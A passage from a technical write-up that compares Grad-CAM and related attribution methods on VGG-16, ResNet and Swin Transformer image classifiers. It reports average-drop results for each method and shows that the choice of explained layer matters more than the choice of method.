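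So the VGG-16 result is mainly evidence against the measures. It gives some support to XGrad-CAM, which derives its weights from the efficiency and sensitivity axioms and also has the highest ADCC of the three (78.81, against 78.39 for HiResCAM and 78.14 for Grad-CAM). HiResCAM scores slightly higher than Grad-CAM because ADCC penalises broad maps. None of the three methods is exact here, and their ranking depends on how much the measure rewards breadth.

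### Further from the score

A method that approximately satisfies an axiom at one layer can do badly at the layer before it. XGrad-CAM, for example, loses its advantage over Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. On ResNet-50, its average drop there is 40.03%, compared with 16.91% for Grad-CAM. It also does much worse than Grad-CAM on the other five networks in the last table, and on VGG-16 its average drop of 77.24% is worse than that of random weights. This is probably because XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of a channel's activations, which can be close to zero at this layer.

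The largest effects in the benchmark appear inside the Swin Transformers. Cai compared the normalisation layer directly before the pooling with the first normalisation layer of the last transformer block, which is commonly used for these networks. The table gives the average drop at the commonly used layer, with Grad-CAM's result at the layer before the pooling for comparison.

| Network | Grad-CAM before the pooling | Grad-CAM, earlier layer | HiResCAM, earlier layer | ShapleyCAM, earlier layer | Random weights, earlier layer |
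|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 31.89 | 85.97 | 89.56 | 74.69 | 70.38 |
| Swin-S | 26.28 | 82.00 | 90.59 | 64.84 | 66.28 |
| Swin-B | 27.52 | 87.08 | 89.57 | 64.81 | 66.78 |
| Swin-L | 33.91 | 81.60 | 86.57 | 72.80 | 67.07 |

At the earlier layer, Grad-CAM does worse than random weights on all four networks, and HiResCAM, which removes the averaging, does even worse. Self-attention comes between this layer and the output score, and it makes each location's output depend on what the other locations contain. Cai suggests that the first- and second-order expansions behind these methods can't approximate a function this complicated well.

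A skip connection also carries the block's input around this normalisation layer. A map computed at this layer leaves out whatever reaches the score through the skip connection, whichever attribution method we use.

ShapleyCAM does better than Grad-CAM on all four networks, which suggests that curvature matters here. But it does only about as well as random weights, and its maps are much brighter than Grad-CAM's. On Swin-B, for example, the complexity is 29.36 for ShapleyCAM and 12.53 for Grad-CAM. So we can't separate the benefit of the second derivatives from the benefit of a broader map.

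Variants that apply ReLU to each product of gradient and activation before summing over channels score best at this layer, with average drops between 45% and 53%. Cai doubts that these variants explain the network better, because they tend to highlight whatever is in the foreground. Cai used each method to explain ResNet-18's score for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid and the network's least likely class for a photograph of a cat and a dog. The variants still highlighted the animals, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing.

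### Nil, small or large

| Network | Explained layer | Sources of error in Grad-CAM | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, EfficientNet, Swin and others that pool | Directly before the pooling | None for the raw score | Nil; at most 0.07 points of average drop for Cai's curved output |
| ResNet, ResNeXt and MobileNet | Last convolution | Averaging and curvature | Small: 0.9 to 1.4 points between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM |
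| VGG-16 | Directly before the 7 by 7 pooling | Averaging and curvature | Small: 2.4 points between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM |
| ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling | Last convolution | Averaging | Visible to people, and large for some classes |
| Swin | First normalisation layer of the last block | Averaging and strong curvature | Large: Grad-CAM does worse than random weights |

The search engines don't fit neatly into this table. They use pooling, so Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm, but cosine similarity makes their output nonlinear. Integrated Gradients' lead over Grad-CAM on these models ranges from zero for ResNet-50 on MS COCO to 0.27 for the ResNet-50 trained on birds.

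"Small" in the second and third rows describes the difference between scores, not between maps. Two maps can highlight different places and still have the same average drop, for example when the head can recognise a dog equally well from its face or its body. For VGG-16, the missing measurement is the distance between Grad-CAM's map and sampled Shapley values for the 49 locations. Measuring it would take a few thousand evaluations of the head per image, which is feasible for a few hundred images.

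For networks that pool, the choice of layer matters far more than the choice between Grad-CAM and its corrected versions. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM both give an average drop of 27.52% when applied directly before the pooling. Applying Grad-CAM at the first normalisation layer of the last block instead raises the average drop to 87.08%.
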